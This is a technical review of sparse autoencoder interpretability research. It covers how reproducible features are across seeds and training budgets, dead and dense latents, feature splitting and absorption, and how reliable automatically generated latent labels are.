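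Sparsity usually helps to pin down individual directions, but it can fail when many features lie in the same few dimensions. Suppose that several features lie in one plane. Let $B$ be a matrix of two vectors that span the plane, so that any point in it is $Bc$ for some pair of numbers $c$. For any rotation $R$,

$$Bc = (BR)(R^{-1}c),$$

so the rotated vectors $BR$ describe the same points equally well. Latents can take only positive values, so an SAE needs at least three to cover the whole plane, but it can still place them at many different angles. The spark condition fails too, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

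Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They spread the directions of 80 features over the whole space and confined the other 20 to one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out features almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

A free choice of angle can't fully explain a figure that low. At the threshold of 0.7, two vectors match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so four latents spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. The learned latents for this group probably also pointed partly out of the plane and mixed in other features. This fits the further finding that the spaces these latents spanned in different runs were clearly more similar than expected by chance.

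The information needed to find the 20 features was still present. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which only one unstable latent fired and added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error. The sum should be close to one of the true features in the plane. Clustering these sums brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method used the known number of hidden features, so it is useful for diagnosing the toy model but not for training real SAEs.

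In GPT-2, they looked for signs of the same thing by measuring how many dimensions the unstable and stable decoder vectors fill. Their measure, the effective rank, is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$th singular value's share of the total. It is high if the vectors spread evenly over many directions. In samples of equal size, unstable vectors had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, depending on the cut-off, and stable ones about 620. The main directions of the unstable vectors in one run also described the unstable vectors of other runs well. And a classifier that learned to recognise unstable vectors in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, then, but they come from a region that does.

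That region is much larger than the plane in the toy model, which filled 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6% of the space. The unstable vectors in GPT-2 fill about 60%. Features spread over several hundred dimensions would normally be easy to tell apart, so a shared region of that size doesn't make every rotation equally good. The region may contain many small groups of features, each free to rotate separately. *From Plato to Aristotle* also places this approximate freedom within groups of latents that fire together. Gerasimov and colleagues present their evidence as support for one mechanism and don't claim that it produces every unstable feature.

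### Crowded features are more stable

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more likely to reappear. They measured crowding as a latent's mean cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This measure alone predicted which latents were stable with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable because nearby latents would have more freedom to rotate.

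Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired and found that they were the same features, even for crowded latents, where a neighbour of the true partner could be close enough to be mistaken for it. The typical correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. Correlations were slightly higher in the most crowded tenth of latents than in the most isolated tenth.

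This result rules out the simple idea that crowding causes disagreement. It doesn't refute the account based on shared spaces, because ten close neighbours and a 450-dimensional region describe the dictionary at very different scales. The result also suggests that many unstable latents are isolated vectors that only one run found.

### Concepts that form curved surfaces

The accounts so far treat a feature as a straight direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour or the day of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie near a curved line or surface, called a manifold. For example, the days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output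 smoothly, so the model appears to use this shape.

An SAE can represent a curved surface in two main ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents whose vectors span the space containing the surface, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Or it can tile the surface, with each latent responding to one region. Both allow several valid dictionaries, because in capture different sets of vectors can span the same space, and in tiling the borders between regions can fall in different places.

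They built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions to test which of these an SAE uses. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best at a $k$ of about 4. At lower values, unrelated groups of latents covered different parts of a shape. At higher values, many redundant latents fired at each point, which they call dilution.

Dilution was also the usual result for SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction of a known surface kept improving with more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the surface occupied. To represent years, for example, most of the SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired at ten-year intervals, and others that responded to the decade.

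Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different seeds lead to different but equally valid bases or tilings. The experiments on artificial shapes and Llama show that such alternatives exist, but not how often changing the seed leads to a different one. For a simple shape, the difference might not show up when decoder vectors are compared. If one dictionary has seven latents evenly spaced around a circle and another has seven shifted by half a step, each vector is only 26 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.90. Every latent would count as matched even though it responds to a different stretch of the circle than its counterpart. On surfaces with more dimensions, the vectors could differ much more.

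SAEs can miss features even when none of them lie on curved surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a test in which every feature was a straight direction, and no SAE recovered them all cleanly.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

A feature in a narrow dictionary often becomes several in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

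A wider SAE can also combine features that a narrower one keeps apart. Suppose the data contain three kinds of shape, each in three colours. Six latents are enough to describe them, one for each colour and each shape, and two fire each time. With nine latents, the SAE can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to fire. If the colour and shape vectors are perpendicular and each has a value of 1, the ReLU sparsity penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. The loss therefore favours combinations, even if colour and shape are independent.

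This example also shows how splitting can lead runs with different seeds to learn different features. An SAE with seven latents could use six for the basic features and the seventh for a combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, each would lower the loss by the same amount, and two runs would pick the same one one time in nine. The identifiability assumption therefore fails even with simple true features and unlimited data.

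In the same example, the "blue" latent no longer needs to fire on blue squares. This is called absorption, and hierarchies also encourage it. Every golden retriever is a dog, so one latent that writes both "dog" and "golden retriever" can fire in place of two. The "dog" latent then doesn't fire on golden retrievers, an exception missing from its label. Runs may differ in which exceptions they learn, although the absorption experiments described here don't measure that.

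*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses the effect of width to argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be divided further. The main evidence comes from eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test whether a narrower dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a wider one. Latents whose cosine similarity was below 0.7 with every latent in the narrower dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Those with a closer match usually made reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice.

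"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are indivisible by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts found this way resembled latents in narrower dictionaries. A wide dictionary's latents can therefore be combinations of other features. But the second SAE also has a chosen width and sparsity, so there is no more reason to think its parts are indivisible.

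The argument is strongest against the idea that widening a dictionary gradually completes one fixed list of features. It leaves open whether a canonical set exists, and the paper recommends choosing a width to suit the task. Some features do persist as width increases, since those counted in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* had a match in every larger dictionary.

### Which causes could more training remove?

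More training helps when one dictionary has a lower loss than the others and the run hasn't reached it yet. Rare features are the clearest case, because ten times as many tokens usually means ten times as many examples of each feature. But longer training doesn't add latents, so if 80 rare features have to share one or two, it can at best settle how the features share them. A dictionary may therefore need to be both wider and trained for longer.

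Training for longer can also help with shallow local optima, because each update uses a different batch of data and the resulting noise can push a run out of them. It will probably not help when a dictionary would need large, coordinated changes to improve.

If two bases of a plane, two tilings of a surface or two ways of combining features have the same loss, more training won't favor one over the other. The same applies to surplus latents that have no feature of their own. Absorption is a worse problem because it lowers the loss, and it increased with the training budget among the ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues.

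One experiment suggests that training can move a dictionary away from reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features most likely to reappear across runs, none of which had a reappearance probability near zero, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens. Some of its features then drifted towards directions that other runs rarely find. If undertraining were the only cause of instability, starting from reproducible features should have prevented this drift. The less reproducible directions were evidently useful for reconstruction, which would help explain why the unstable share levels off at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

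## What do dead and dense latents say about training?

Most dictionaries contain some latents that barely behave like features. Dead latents do not fire for millions of tokens, while dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on nearly all of them. Either kind could result from a training failure or from how the language model's activations are arranged. Longer training fixes only some of them.

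### How a latent dies

A latent that outputs zero on every token gets no learning signal, because a small change to its weights does not affect the reconstruction.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways this happens in a TopK SAE. A latent's score can be negative on every input, or it can be positive but never among the $k$ largest. Both often happen before training begins. If $w$ is a latent's encoder vector and $\mu$ is the average activation, the latent's starting score is

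$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is much larger than the second, the random direction of $w$ determines whether the latent fires. A latent pointing away from the mean never fires, and one pointing strongly towards it always fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this problem by $\gamma$, the size of the mean divided by the size of the variation around it. For normally distributed activations, the share of latents that start with a negative score on all of $N$ sample tokens is

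$$\Phi(-C/\gamma), \qquad C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 42% at $\gamma = 20$. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. Competition for the top $k$ places can kill far more. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, up to 99.2% can start dead, because the same 64 win on every token.

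Longer training helps revive dead latents, but very slowly. A dead latent's weights don't update, so something else has to change first. In artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that others had outranked revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the others' values shrank. Latents with negative scores could revive only as the SAE's bias absorbed the mean, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were dead by then.

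Starting the bias at the centre of the activations removes the problem almost entirely. In ESM3, a protein model, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to near zero. Centring also made the dictionary more useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

### Remedies and current rates

In 2024, dead latents were a serious obstacle to wide dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had 34 million latents, eight times as many as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones (roughly 12 million). Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it.

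They reduced this mainly with two changes. The first is tied starting weights, so each latent's encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector, though training can then move them apart. When a latent fires, it therefore adds the same direction it responds to into the reconstruction, which is useful from the first step. If the two vectors were unrelated, the latent would add a random direction, and training would tend to lower its activation until it stopped firing. This is probably why tying helps, although Gao and colleagues measured only the effect.

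The second change is an auxiliary loss, known as AuxK, that gives dead latents something to learn. It takes the error left by the live latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the values of those dead latents. Training adds this term to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32, and uses about 10% more compute as a result. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary were still dead, which is more than a million.

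AuxK doesn't give every dead latent a learning signal. It usually sets negative scores to zero, so a latent whose scores are all negative gets none. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly stopped other latents from falling into that state during training. At one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without remedies, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes a modified AuxK that lets a small signal through for negative scores. In a small artificial test, this restored the signal to latents that got none from ordinary AuxK.

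Dead latents are now rare in most SAEs on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and Li recorded at most three per run. Rates vary more elsewhere. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports dead-latent rates for SAEs trained on text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare documents.

| Study | Model | Width | Setting | Dead latents |
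|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | ReLU | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Tied start and AuxK | 7% |
| Li | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | k = 32, auxiliary loss | at most 0.02% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | k = 64, tied start and AuxK | 0.17% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | k = 64, no auxiliary loss | 29.4% |
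| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | k = 64, auxiliary loss | 0.4% |

Dead latents also can't be a general explanation for disagreement between seeds. Li's dictionaries had almost none, yet only a fifth of their latents closely matched across seeds.

### How long must a latent be silent?

These percentages depend on how long a latent must go without activating to count as dead. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. One hundred steps cover about 0.4 million tokens with batches of 4,096 tokens, but about 13 million with the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used.

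Checking for dead latents over a short window of tokens can misclassify working latents for rare features as dead. If a latent fires at random on one token in a million, the chance that it never fires in a window of $W$ tokens is about $e^{-W/1{,}000{,}000}$, which is 37% for 1 million tokens and 0.005% for 10 million. For a latent that fires on one token in 10 million, the chances are 90% and 37%. Real firings tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps between firings even more likely.

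The window also affects training, because AuxK uses it to choose which latents to revive. If the window is too short, AuxK will also train latents for rare features on leftover error that may be unrelated to those features.

### When most of the dictionary is dead

Lim and colleagues used tied starting weights and AuxK in all their SAEs. After 1 billion tokens, 0.17% of latents were dead at $k = 64$ and 1.4% at $k = 128$, but 69.3% were dead at $k = 256$. They counted a latent as live only if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens. If the dead and live counts used the same tokens, the dictionary at $k = 256$ divides as follows.

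| Latents at k = 256 | Share of dictionary | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 69.3% | 5,680 |
| Fire fewer than 100 times | 9.3% | 760 |
| Fire at least 100 times | 21.4% | 1,750 |
| Stable across all three seeds | 3.4% | 280 |

Counting only live latents raises the stable share from 3.4% to about 16% (280 of 1,750). Including the latents that fire fewer than 100 times lowers it to about 11%. Both figures are far below the 64% at $k = 64$, so Lim and colleagues conclude that dead latents don't explain the low stability.

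The paper is right that dead latents don't fully explain the drop in stability between $k = 64$ and $k = 256$, but they explain a large part of it. At $k = 64$, about two thirds of live latents were stable, and the stable share of the whole dictionary was 64%. If the live latents at $k = 256$ had been equally stable, that share would still have fallen to 14%. If almost every latent had stayed alive but only 16% of the live ones were stable, it would have fallen to about 15%.

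Lim and colleagues also checked whether the usual similarity threshold of 0.7 was too strict at $k = 256$. A threshold based on chance similarity raised the matched share from 1–4.4% to 12.6–15%, compared with 66–84% at the smaller values of $k$. Near-duplicate latents were too rare to affect the result.

The dead latents and the disagreement may have a common cause. With $k$ at half the number of dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations in many ways, and Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. AuxK would then have little error left to reconstruct, and training would only weakly favour any particular dictionary. But a higher $k$ can also mean fewer dead latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, without the auxiliary loss, the dead share fell from 29.4% at $k = 64$ to 4.1% at $k = 256$, presumably because more latents could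 be active at once.

At $k = 256$, most of the dictionary is dead, and many of the live latents are dense. If 256 latents fire on each token and nearly all the firing comes from the same 1,750, the average live latent fires on about 15% of tokens.

### Latents that almost never fire

Some latents fire so rarely that they are nearly dead. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a one-layer language model, described a separate cluster of latents with extremely low firing rates. Such a latent might represent a rare concept, or it might have learned nothing useful.

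Artificial data can separate these possibilities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the apparently dead latents in some of their SAEs fired occasionally, but less than once per million samples. Even the rarest feature they built into the data should appear about 500 times in a million samples, so these latents can't have been reliable detectors of any real feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local optima. The problem was worst when few latents could fire at once, and the auxiliary loss didn't eliminate it. ReLU SAEs avoided it if training raised the sparsity penalty gradually.

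Language contains many rare concepts, so the same argument doesn't work for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, such as particular strings of characters. A latent like this can be accurate and still be missing from most other runs.

Longer training reduces the number of dead latents in some settings. In an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw the number rise early and then generally fall when they used tied starting weights, AuxK or both. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced the number. But a revived latent may still fire very rarely, so a drop in dead latents doesn't show that rarely firing latents are disappearing.

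Lim and colleagues' SAEs still had many rare latents after training on 1 billion tokens. About 2.5% of the dictionary at $k = 64$ and 9% at $k = 128$ fired at least once but fewer than 100 times in the test text. A latent at the upper end of that range would have fired about 76,000 times during training if its rate had been constant. A lack of training examples is therefore a poor explanation for some of these latents. Measuring how their number changes with the training budget would settle whether longer training removes them, but nobody seems to have done this.

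### Are dense latents a mistake?

A latent that fires on half of all text doesn't look like a specific feature, and labels for dense latents are often poor. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that fired on 99.3% of samples and had a label with an F1 score of only 0.40. Simon and colleagues also show how such latents can arise by accident, since a large constant offset in the activations makes some latents fire on everything from the start.

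Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents does not penalise an SAE for having a few dense latents that are hard to interpret. For example, 100 latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens make up under 1% of a dictionary of 16,384, but on average at least ten of them fire on each token.

One response is to change the loss to discourage dense latents, as in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. A reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a space that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents would improve interpretability scores but make the dictionary less faithful.

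In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this alternative on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the first. It had far fewer. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The results were the same at SAE widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

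This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses those directions. If a constant offset causes some dense latents, they will point along it, and removing the subspace they span will also remove the offset. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents aligned with the SAE's decoder bias, which should represent any constant offset.

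They also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. For each latent $i$, they calculated

$$s_i = \max_{j\ne i}\big[\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)\big],$$

where $e$ and $d$ are the encoder and decoder vectors. The score approaches 1 when another latent has both vectors reversed. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues didn't find any.) Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. Because latents take only positive values, a quantity that varies in both directions needs such a pair.

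The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed stable for the rest of the 1-billion-token runs. Sun and colleagues take this plateau as a sign of consistent structure in the activations, and it rules out noise from late in training. But latents that always fire because of their starting weights would also appear early, so the plateau doesn't rule out that cause. The individual latents may also have kept changing while their number stayed constant.

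### What dense latents represent

The stronger evidence that some dense latents are useful comes from what they do. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or input | Sentence and paragraph positions before layer 10, input position throughout |
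| Context-binding | The current topic, with a different meaning in each text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which word comes next | Final layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Many layers |

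It makes sense for several of these to be dense. For example, a model always needs information about its approximate position in a sentence, and at layer 25 the latent for next tokens starting with "R" fired on 16% of tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested two of the classes by intervening on the model. Removing the direction of one nullspace pair made the model's predictions less spread out. The effect was much smaller when they froze the step that rescales activations, so this direction seems to control the model's confidence through that step.

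Context-binding latents are a problem for the idea that each latent has one fixed meaning. One pair of them switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent of such a pair, its output often moved towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. A language model could match the output to one of the two latents in at least 95% of cases when given examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, it couldn't tell which latent matched in 53% to 80% of cases. A label based on many unrelated texts would therefore probably miss what these latents do.

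More than half of the dense latents fit none of the classes, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

### Do dense latents recur across seeds?

There is little direct evidence on this. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports in its abstract that the space dense latents span is robust to the seed, but the individual latents are not. The abstract gives no figures for either claim, and no later study seems to have repeated the removal experiment with several seeds.

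The claim is plausible, because dense latents often fire together. As Sun and colleagues point out, sparsity then does little to favour the true dense features over combinations of them, so training with different seeds could produce different axes for the same space. Opposite pairs don't prevent this, because both latents in a pair can rotate together and stay opposite.

This may still be compatible with the high agreement that Song and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found among the most frequent latents, because many of those latents may not have been dense. Song and colleagues' most frequent group started at a firing rate of 2.7%.

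## Do labels change with seed and budget?

Most people who use a dictionary read its labels rather than its vectors. Labels change with the seed and the training budget, mainly because the latents they describe are different features. The labelling process also adds variation. A label can accurately predict when a latent fires even if no other run finds that latent.

### How a language model labels a latent

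A dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so a language model, called the explainer, labels them. Gerasimov and colleagues used the SAEBench pipeline, which is typical. For each latent, it collects the 10 passages on which the latent fires most strongly and samples 5 more. The explainer reads these 15 passages and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of several new passages make the latent fire. The detection score is the share of correct predictions.

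Two other scores test a description on individual tokens. In fuzzing, the language model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks fit the description. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

Detection scores from different studies are hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues used 14 passages per latent, with an uneven mix of activating and non-activating passages, so the guessing level there is not 0.5. If a label's true accuracy is 0.85, its measured score has a standard error of about 0.1 on 14 passages and 0.025 on 200. The 14-passage scores are fine for averages but imprecise for any one latent.

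### Matched latents and their labels

Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by decoder similarity. A language model then rated the similarity of the two labels in each pair from 1 to 10. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 pairs.

| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
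| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Features with more similar vectors clearly get more similar labels. Because 83% of the pairs are in the last group, the average pair in this dictionary would score about 7.5. But the last group covers a very wide range of similarities, so the table doesn't show how similar two vectors must be before their labels agree, or whether the usual threshold of 0.7 is suitable here.

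Ghosh and colleagues compared labels across training budgets instead of seeds. They picked one pair of matched ReLU latents at each of three levels of average encoder and decoder similarity.

| Mean cosine | Label after 5 million tokens | Label after 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | The word "average" and surrounding mathematical or statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting, LaTeX code, variable subscripts, or mathematical expressions |
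| 0.4 to 0.6 | Medical topics, particularly cancer, diseases, and research | Mathematical expressions, code snippets, formatting symbols, or sequential lists |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than" or "as" | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than" or "more" |

The first row's labels are closer in topic than the second row's, even though its vectors are less similar. This is probably chance, since there is only one pair per level.

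Paulo and Belrose give similar examples for two seeds. A latent for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations has a partner labeled "Punctuation marks", with a cosine similarity of 0.44. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.75, both labels are about percent signs. For pairs below 0.7, they chose examples in which the first label scored well and the second scored badly, so those pairs don't show how much partners usually differ.

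### Accurate labels for features that other runs missed

Paulo and Belrose labelled every latent in two dictionaries of 32,768. The average detection score was 0.72, and half of the scores fell between 0.62 and 0.80. Latents found by more of the nine seeds scored higher on average, so label quality is some evidence of reproducibility. But a significant fraction of the latents found by only one seed also scored highly.

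Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency. The share of labels with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large among stable latents as among unstable ones. But their counts suggest that filtering by label score wouldn't be a good way to remove unstable latents. For an analysis of wording, they kept only labels that scored above 0.7, which left 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable latents. Assuming they labelled the whole dictionary, about 64% of the unstable latents and 77% of the stable ones passed, so the filter lowered the unstable share of the two groups combined only from 16% to 13%.

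Label scores are no better at indicating whether a dictionary has trained for long enough. Ghosh and colleagues found that these scores vary moderately with the training budget and don't rise steadily, even though the latents keep getting closer to those of the long run. In two of their ReLU settings on Gemma-2-2B, both with 16,384 latents, the pattern depended on the sparsity penalty.

| Sparsity penalty | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
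|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| 0.015 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

With the slightly stronger penalty, the scores rose at every step, but only by 0.038 in total. In other configurations, the shortest runs had the best labels.

### Labels for random networks

Heap et al. tested whether a good label shows that a feature is part of what a language model has learned. If it does, SAEs trained on a network with random weights should get bad labels. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies of each model, then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents per SAE and score the labels by fuzzing.

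For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores therefore measure a consistent link between the text and the latent. A random network can preserve that link because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for one word, and a label that names the word will be accurate.

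The overlap doesn't hold for every model. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap et al. also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. This suggests that trained models have more abstract features in their later layers, and that label scores don't capture the difference. Heap et al. don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

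Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a random GPT-2. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, but the SAEs could still get high detection scores. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which these label scores would not have done reliably.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the dictionary instead of the language model. In one version, each decoder vector starts in a random direction and must stay within 37 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.8). The labels of 200 such latents averaged a score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Two of these dictionaries trained with different seeds would start from unrelated directions and probably share few features, yet their labels would score almost as well as an ordinary SAE's.

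Fixing the encoder at random values lowered scores much more, and only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. This difference makes sense because a label describes when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A good label is therefore some evidence that the encoder has learned a recognisable pattern, but very little evidence about the decoder vector, which most studies use to match features.

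Some other measures of interpretability also fail such controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs trained on CLIP, a model of images and captions, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching scores and a measure called TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from both controls.

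### Substrings and phrases

A label's wording is a better indicator of reproducibility than its score. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appear in labels that scored above 0.7.

| Word in the label | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 5.8% |
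| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Labels of unstable latents tend to describe spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Labels of stable latents more often describe what words do in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or phrases that express purpose, like "so as to".

The wording of labels changes abruptly just above the cut-off for unstable latents. Among latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs, the share of labels containing "substring" has dropped to 21%, and the share containing "phrase" has already risen to 21%. Latents that almost never reappear therefore seem to be a distinct kind, not just the end of a gradual scale. They also resemble the latents that Heap et al. found in random networks, which respond to one or a few tokens.

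GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone. Gerasimov and colleagues showed it 50 labels from each group, with the groups marked only as 0 or 1, and it then classified 88 of 100 new labels correctly. Given the sample size, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

This is strong evidence that the groups differ, but the test would identify unstable latents less reliably in practice. Half of the 100 labels were for unstable latents, whereas in the dictionary stable latents outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. At that ratio, if GPT-5 made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, slightly under 60% of the latents it classified as unstable would actually be unstable. The test also left out the latents in between, which are over a third of the dictionary. Because stable latents are more common, the word "substring" in a label is only weak evidence that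 the latent is unstable. From the percentages in the table, about 400 unstable latents and 740 stable ones have that word in their labels.

### Three reasons for a different label

Matched latents from two runs can get different labels because they represent different features, because the explainer was given different examples, or because the explainer's output varies between attempts. Only the first reason reflects a difference between the dictionaries. To measure the effects of the other two, researchers have to label the same latent more than once.

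van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, come closest to this. They took about 250 latents at a time from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and varied one part of the labelling pipeline while holding the rest constant. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

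where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. A value near 1 means that a latent gets nearly the same score each time. Near 0, the score says almost nothing about the latent.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
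|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

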